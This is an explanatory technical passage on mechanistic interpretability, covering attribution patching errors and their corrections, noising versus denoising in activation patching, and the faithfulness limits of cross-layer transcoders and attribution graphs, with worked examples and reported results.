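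Suppose $M(a)=a^2$, with $a=1$ and $\delta=1$. The true effect is $2^2-1^2=3$. The slope at $a=1$ is 2, so the linear estimate is 2. The estimate is too low because the slope increases between $a=1$ and $a=2$. Adding the second-order term, $\tfrac12 M''(a)\,\delta^2=\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot1=1$, gives exactly 3.

The second-order estimate isn't usually exact. For $M(a)=a^3$ and the same shift, the true effect is 7, the linear estimate is 3 and the second-order estimate is 6.

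Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the general form of this calculation to study the error:

$$E = \Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, then $|\Phi|\le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. For $a^3$, $L_3$ is 6, so the bound is 1, which equals the remaining error.

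### Where the curvature is

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component, not from curvature at the component itself. This has to be true for attention heads, whose output passes only through a matrix before it joins the residual stream, so all the curvature comes later.

For neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature $f''(z)$ of the neuron's own activation function $f$, where $z$ is the neuron's input. The correlation between the two curvatures was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750%, larger than with no correction.

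This comparison is less convincing than the argument about heads. If the neuron's output is $u=f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{du} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{du^2}.$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by how strongly the model's output responds to the neuron. The local correction leaves out that multiplier, so it may fail partly because it has the wrong scale. Zhang and Wang's other results also suggest that local curvature matters. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the median error was 35.2% when they took the gradient before the activation function and 4.3% when they took it after. Replacing either $z$ or $u$ with its corrupted value has the same effect, so most of the difference presumably comes from treating $f$ as a straight line. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the gradient after the activation function.

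### Flagging and correcting bad estimates

Zhang and Wang's **reliability score** compares the second-order term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the $a^2$ example, the score is $2/(2\cdot2)=0.5$, and the error is also half the estimate. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest shifts or the smallest effects.

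The correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. It needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full Hessian, which would be impractical to write out. Software computes the gradient $g$, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result to get $H\delta$. The whole calculation takes about three times as much compute as plain attribution patching.

The corrections take little compute only when all components are treated together. Zhang and Wang describe how to extract each component's correction from a single matrix-vector product for the whole model. If that product includes every component's shift, the correction for component $i$ becomes $\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with the other components. Isolating $\tfrac12\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$ takes more compute.

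One correction can also overshoot. Take $M(a)=1-e^{-a}$, which levels off as $a$ grows, with $a=0$ and $\delta=4$. The true effect is 0.98, the linear estimate is 4 and the second-order estimate is $4-8=-4$, so the correction makes the error larger. The multi-step version splits the shift into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{ms}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta .$$

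Four steps give 0.78 in this example. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. For $a^3$, going from one step to two cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on attention heads in several open models, using three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the third task, it must complete facts. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

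| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error because the shift is too large. Five steps bring the error slightly below the original 22.3%.

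Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time with ten steps, still left an error of 40.6% on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so either these step counts are far too small for these prompts or much of the remaining error has another source.

Errors of this size can change which components a researcher investigates. Head L4H11 of GPT-2 small (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) has a true effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th. The reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, so a researcher using the score would know to check the head.

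### AtP\* and later repairs

An earlier repair, Kramár and colleagues' AtP\*, targets two ways in which attribution patching misses important components.

The first is saturation. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one token, small changes to its queries or keys (the vectors it compares to set its attention weights) hardly affect those weights. The gradient is then close to zero, even if the full patch would move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

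Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component seems a tenth as important as it is. To reduce this error, AtP\* repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, then averages the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer.

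Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. They focus on ranking because researchers can then check the top candidates with exact patching. This check removes false positives but doesn't find components that were ranked too low to be checked.

Zhang and Wang later reimplemented AtP\* and compared it with their own one-step correction on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons measured before the activation function, the error fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP\* and to 11.7% with the correction. This wasn't the best test of AtP\*, because the attention fix in AtP\* is for queries and keys, and the comparison used head outputs and neurons.

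*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up from the same year, was less favourable to second-order corrections. It tested several methods on the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. On the IOI task, correcting 256 neurons with the four-step method took about 132 seconds per layer, while exact patching of every neuron took 125 seconds. On the other two tasks, exact patching took at most about half as long as the four-step method. AtP\* combined with 256 exact measurements was hardly more accurate than plain attribution patching with a similar amount of checking.

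Their alternative relies on many components having errors of the same sign on the same prompt. It measures the effects of 64 neurons exactly, chosen to cover small and large estimates, and takes the median of their errors. It then makes another 192 exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.2.

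On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The sample needs to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in one model. The learned errors came mostly from prompts on which the component's estimated effect was large, and these prompts don't necessarily represent the rest.

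### Noising and denoising

Exact patching would remove all these estimation errors, but it can be done in two directions, and the results can differ greatly. The steps above use **noising**, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. **Denoising** puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient to restore it.

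An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between noising and denoising. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present there. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so noising finds every part of the circuit. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone does restore it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the results of all the earlier steps.

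Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact relationship between the two measurements. Let $Y(r,m)$ be the output when the component is in state $m$ and everything that bypasses it is in state $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The bypass includes the residual stream from earlier layers and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer. Layers after the component recompute as usual. Then

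$$\text{denoising} = Y(0,1)-Y(0,0),$$

$$\text{noising} = Y(1,1)-Y(1,0) = \text{denoising} + \text{INT}.$$

INT is the same interaction $I$ that separated AND from OR in the input scores, but here the two inputs are the component and its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure indirect effect. Noising measures this effect plus INT.

| | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
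|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |

Shapley values gave every input ½ in both cases because, with two inputs, they average the noising and denoising effects.

Denoising measures a component's effect when everything around it is corrupted, although "pure" could suggest that it isolates what the component does by itself. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would exchange the denoising and noising measurements and reverse their signs, so neither is more the component's real effect than the other. Even if patching a component in one direction has an effect, other components may be able to produce the same change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a patched component "the mechanism" for this reason, and supports testing both directions as a practical step.

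### When the interaction is large

If the downstream computation is a smooth function of the residual stream, the interaction is

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B,\qquad |\text{INT}|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\| .$$

Here $\Psi$ is the output measure as a function of the stream, $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in the bypass. $\bar H$ is the average Hessian of $\Psi$ over the region spanned by $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and the maximum is over the same region. The interaction is zero if either difference is zero or if the downstream computation is linear in that region.

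The function $a^2$ shows how this relates to attribution patching. Suppose the component and the bypass each add 1 to the stream in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is the square of the total. Noising gives $2^2-1^2=3$ and denoising gives $1^2-0^2=1$. They differ by the interaction, which is 2, as the formula predicts ($1\cdot2\cdot1$). The second-order correction earlier gave exactly 3, the noising effect. A better estimate of the noising effect therefore includes the interaction more accurately but does not remove it.

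Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects exactly for every attention head in GPT-2 small and compared the two rankings, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names with none repeated | 0.509 |

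The two IOI rows use the same model and task, so the correlation dropped from 0.919 to 0.509 because the corrupted prompts changed. In some other models, it was as low as 0.10.

Choosing very similar prompts keeps the interaction small, but it can also hide important components. In GPT-2 small, head L5H5 is one of several heads that detect the repeated name in an IOI prompt. Noising ranks it second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. When the names are swapped instead, a name still repeats, and L5H5 drops out of the top 26.

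Tests on toy models can also miss the interaction. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because they know the right answer in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. If no operation combines two variables, the effects of changing them add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 compiled programs. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being tested on interactions.

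### Groups of components

Researchers often use the scores of single components to choose a group, then patch the whole group to test it. This adds further interactions. For a group $C$ in a clean run,

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\text{noising}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge2}\text{xINT}(T),$$

where $Y(C)$ is the output after patching every member of $C$, and $\text{xINT}(T)$ is the part of the effect that exists only when all members of $T$ change together. For a pair under AND, each noising effect is 1 and the joint effect is also 1, so xINT is −1. Under OR, each effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so xINT is +1. These signs are the opposite of those for INT, because xINT starts from a clean run and counts what the second replacement adds to the damage.

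A group of 26 heads has 67,108,837 such terms. They can be large enough that replacing more heads has a smaller effect. In GPT-2 small, replacing the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is corrupted.

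### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting the interaction and ranking components by the pure effect. They use 1,000 IOI prompts paired with prompts that contain unrelated names. The ranks below are out of 144.

| Head and role | Noising (rank) | Denoising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, copies the correct name | +0.294 (12) | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
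| L9H6, copies the correct name | −0.473 (142) | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| L5H5, helps detect the repeated name | +1.082 (2) | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 |
| L4H11, passes on information about the previous token | +0.451 (7) | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 |
| L10H7, pushes against the correct name | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 |

Ranking heads by noising or denoising alone would miss some that matter. Noising makes L9H6 look harmful, although restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run helps a lot. L4H11 looks useless under denoising because a corrupted run has no repeated name for later heads to detect.

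The measurements are more informative when read together. A negative interaction suggests that other parts of the model can partly replace the component. A positive interaction with a pure effect near zero suggests that the component matters only when other parts are also working. L10H7 has a third pattern, a harmful effect that the rest of the model partly offsets. Measuring the interaction for every component takes modest extra computation, one denoising run per component in addition to the noising run.

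However, a single head's interaction doesn't show which other components are responsible for it. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched pairs of heads and found that corrupting L8H6, a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name, makes L5H5 matter less and halves the harm that L10H7 does. The xINT is negative for the pair with L5H5 and positive for the pair with L10H7, so the two positive interactions came from different relationships.

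The roles in the table came from an earlier manual study that had tested groups of heads together. Without that study, the interactions would have been much harder to interpret. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since the pure effect of 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit varied between prompts by more than its average size.

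## Attribution graphs and the parts of a model they hold fixed

Attribution patching makes errors because the network's output doesn't change linearly between an activation and its replacement. Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method that found the Texas features in the Dallas example, addresses this by building an almost linear copy of the model for a single prompt. Contributions add up inside the copy, but whether they are also right about the original model depends on what the researchers replaced or held fixed to build it.

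*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

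$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^k .$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the decoders $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what it writes to each layer. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features,

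$$\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and its predictions have a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error is 21.7%. The middle layers seem hardest to predict. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 27% of the variance was left unexplained on Qwen3-8B, and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same number of active features.

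These errors build up if the CLT replaces every MLP at once, because each layer then works from slightly wrong inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on text where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which filters out the easy cases. The replacement model chose the same top token as the original model about half the time.

Accurate predictions for each layer don't guarantee a good replacement for the whole model either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with simplified versions of the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was within the range of the neuron versions, but their output probabilities were further from the original model's than those of any neuron version. (Some researchers trace circuits in the neurons directly, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron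 Basis* (2026).)

### Making one prompt linear

A replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on the prompt and save three sets of numbers:

- the attention weights of every head
- the denominators that layer normalisation uses to rescale each vector
- the CLT's error, $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$, at every layer and token position, where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output.

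They then build a **local replacement model** that uses these numbers as constants. With fixed attention weights, a head multiplies the vectors it reads by a matrix and adds up fixed fractions of the results. With fixed denominators, normalisation multiplies its input by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

The saved errors make the local model's activations and outputs match the original exactly. For example, if an MLP outputs 5 and the CLT predicts 3, an error node supplies the missing 2. Even if the CLT always predicted zero, the match would be exact, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. So the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is reliable only near one point.

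### Edges and pruning

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT has no account of where the errors come from. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of $s$ raises the input to $t$. If the two features read from layers $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$, then

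$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t},$$

where $J$ adds up every route from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is gradient times input again, with a baseline of zero. Here the gradient is constant unless a feature crosses its threshold, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

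Suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 3, and an attention head with a weight of 0.5 carries it to a target that gains 1 for each unit it receives. The virtual weight is 0.5 and the edge is 1.5. If other features on the same token contribute 6 units, the target receives $0.5\times(3+6)=4.5$. Removing the first feature lowers this to 3, and the drop of 1.5 equals the edge.

But the head may have attended to that token because of the feature. If removing the feature also lowers the attention weight to 0.1, the target receives only $0.1\times6=0.6$, and the drop is 3.9. The graph leaves out 2.4 of this drop, which is the feature's effect through the attention weight. Frozen attention shows what information the heads moved between tokens, but not why.

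Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length is

$$B = P+P^2+P^3+\dots = (I-P)^{-1}-I .$$

By default, pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

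Pruning an attribution graph reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. This figure measures influence, so the answer's logit wouldn't necessarily change by 20%. Influence ignores signs, so if a node receives inputs of +10 and −9, they count as 53% and 47% of the influence on that node, even though they nearly cancel.

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it includes only influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. If errors supply 10% of the input at every node, completeness is 0.9, but the share of influence that can be traced back three steps without reaching an error node is $0.9^3=0.73$. On one example prompt, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61 before pruning. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.95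 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Training the CLT takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Drawing a graph then requires a backward pass for each feature or output whose inputs the researcher wants to trace, and interpreting the graph takes researchers a lot of time.

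### An invented acronym

Given *The National Digital Analytics Group (N*, the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. These activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit for "DAG". Other features activate when the current token is inside an acronym that begins with N.

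The researchers named the features and grouped them by hand. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers treated all three as one unit, which they call a supernode.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each supernode's activations in the original model. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer until they increased the strength to five times the original activation.

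"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

### Testing the graphs against the original model

The acronym experiment tests a few selected paths. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

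That is a good result, but part of the agreement was almost guaranteed. The paper points out that the direct edges are nearly certain to hold because the experiments write the feature's own decoder vectors into the model and keep the original attention patterns. It is more informative to test whether the effects carry on from one feature to the next.

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even with the best possible rescaling, a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the difference in direction could explain most of the error at that layer. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially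 in the size of the changes. The researchers suspect that the fixed denominators cause this growth, since normalisation in the original model would rescale a vector that grew. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so this test can't detect errors caused by freezing them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's, which is only a behavioural test. This is a fair criticism of the top-token comparison, but interventions in the original model test more than whether outputs match. These interventions support using attribution graphs to form hypotheses about mechanisms a few steps long, though they are much weaker support for treating a whole graph as a map of the computation.

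Ameisen and colleagues list these limitations themselves:

| Limitation | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Missing attention circuits | The graph shows that a head copied a name but not how it found the name |
| Reconstruction errors | On a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node |
| Inactive features | "Can't answer" features matter when a familiar name suppresses them, but the graph shows only active features |
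| Complexity | Even pruned graphs take a long time to understand |
| Wrong level of abstraction | Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them |
| Global circuits | Some features have large virtual weights between them but never activate together |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The CLT may produce the right activations by a different computation |

### Why a head attended where it did

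Later work has made the most progress on attention. In one example, the prompt mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but didn't show why the model copied that word and not another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that a head computes before it turns scores into attention weights. The score multiplies the vector at the current position, $x_q$, by a matrix and by the vector at the position the head may attend to, $x_k$. If $x_q=\sum_i a_iu_i$ and $x_k=\sum_j b_jv_j$ are sums of features, then

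$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big),$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so this method scores interactions directly. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for each pair of positions.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. Between distant layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear. They depend on gradients through the original MLP, so an attribution may again hold only very close to the original prompt.

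In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those heads used them to compute attention. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They think other heads normally compensate by attending to the name themselves, an effect that any experiment with frozen attention would miss.

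The method also explains part of how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The original graph mainly showed the model copying the letter B. Kamath and colleagues found that the attention heads attend to the 1945 option because "correct answer" features are active there. But they couldn't fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

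The 2025 method removes much of the attention limitation but not the reconstruction errors. It also explains the score at each position separately, although the final attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Researchers still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter most to the weight.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. After this training, 90% of the attribution in GPT-2 involved 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which could work differently from the original.

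### Tracing a mechanism that was already known

The interpretability company Goodfire tested CLTs on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already studied this task in detail and found MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the CLT reached 59% token accuracy, similar to the original result. Goodfire then traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and checked how the most influential features behaved for other starting years.

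They found relevant features without the careful manual experiments of the earlier study. Several features promoted larger numbers, but some of the most influential did so almost regardless of the starting year. Others contributed only in a narrow range, one for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task, and another promoted even numbers after odd ones.

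The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than like the neurons Hanna and colleagues found. This could be partly because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured each one's contribution in isolation. A study of many prompts might recover a more general mechanism. The replication confirms that CLTs find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but adds to doubts about whether they divide up the computation as the model does.

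Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discuss the result in a joint August 2025 post by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. They think the narrowness probably comes from how training rewards sparse features. They also describe a related problem with addition. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. A CLT can reproduce the output for each prompt while breaking up a structure that connects the prompts.

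The joint post also confirms that the reconstruction problem is common in practice, and that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Training the transcoder to match the original model's output doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment on GPT-2, extra training brought the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

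### Features that skip steps

Sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism even when reconstruction is accurate. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trains a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. The natural solution has two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative. On the input vector $(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, three of these features are active.

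When this input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it. One active feature can then replace three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the original layer has no such feature and treats each input independently. In the toy example, Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where one neuron may serve several features.

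CLTs can also use fewer active features because one feature can write to many layers, which shortens the graphs. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Some of the missing steps are repetitive, such as one Copenhagen feature activating another. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the per-layer version, which the CLT graph didn't show.

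*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training encourages such omissions. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The concatenation of these vectors has length $\sqrt9=3$, so the feature adds much less to the penalty than nine separate features would. The tanh also caps the penalty for any one feature at $\lambda$. Once an early feature is active, letting it write directly to later layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

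The paper demonstrates this on a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the XORs and its second layer combines them. A CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its features went straight from the inputs to the final answer. The original network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron, so it relies on the step that the CLT skipped.

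This toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table easy to learn. The evidence from language models is less conclusive. On Gemma 2 2B, a CLT attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread the credit fairly evenly across layers. When the model completed a memorised software licence, the CLT graph looked like pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph included general features for lists of verbs. Steering those features also changed how the model continued an invented licence. Nobody knows the correct circuit. The transcoders also came from different training runs, so the architecture may not explain all of the difference.

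In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives the wrong output. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange, who led the research, agreed that such tests could be useful but replied that two different circuits can give the same output for every input. For example, one program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the schoolbook method. The right standard depends on the purpose. Correct predictions may be enough for forecasting behaviour, but they don't show whether the model worked out "Texas" before answering "Austin".

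One proposed fix is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs about nine times the penalty of a feature writing to one. Another commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

Zhuo and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B partly support the argument. Their CLT used more features in the early layers than expected from the difficulty of those layers, with 13.8 active per token in layer 3 and 0.9 in the last layer. But the number of active features peaked in layer 16, so the computation wasn't all concentrated in the first few layers. These counts don't show whether the CLT skipped steps within particular circuits.

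The unfaithful-circuits argument strengthens the original paper's warning about mechanistic faithfulness, and no repair has yet removed the problem in a language model. Missing steps are therefore harder to interpret than visible ones. Researchers can test a visible "Texas" step in the original model, as they did with the California swap. If a CLT graph shows a path straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", the model may have skipped the "Texas" step, or the CLT may have left it out.

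## What changes as models and prompts grow

When researchers say an interpretability method "doesn't scale", they may mean that it takes too much computation on a large model, that its estimates get worse, that it leaves more of the model's activity unexplained, or that the explanation gets too long to read. These problems have different causes, and one can get worse in a larger model while another stays the same or improves.

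### Computing cost

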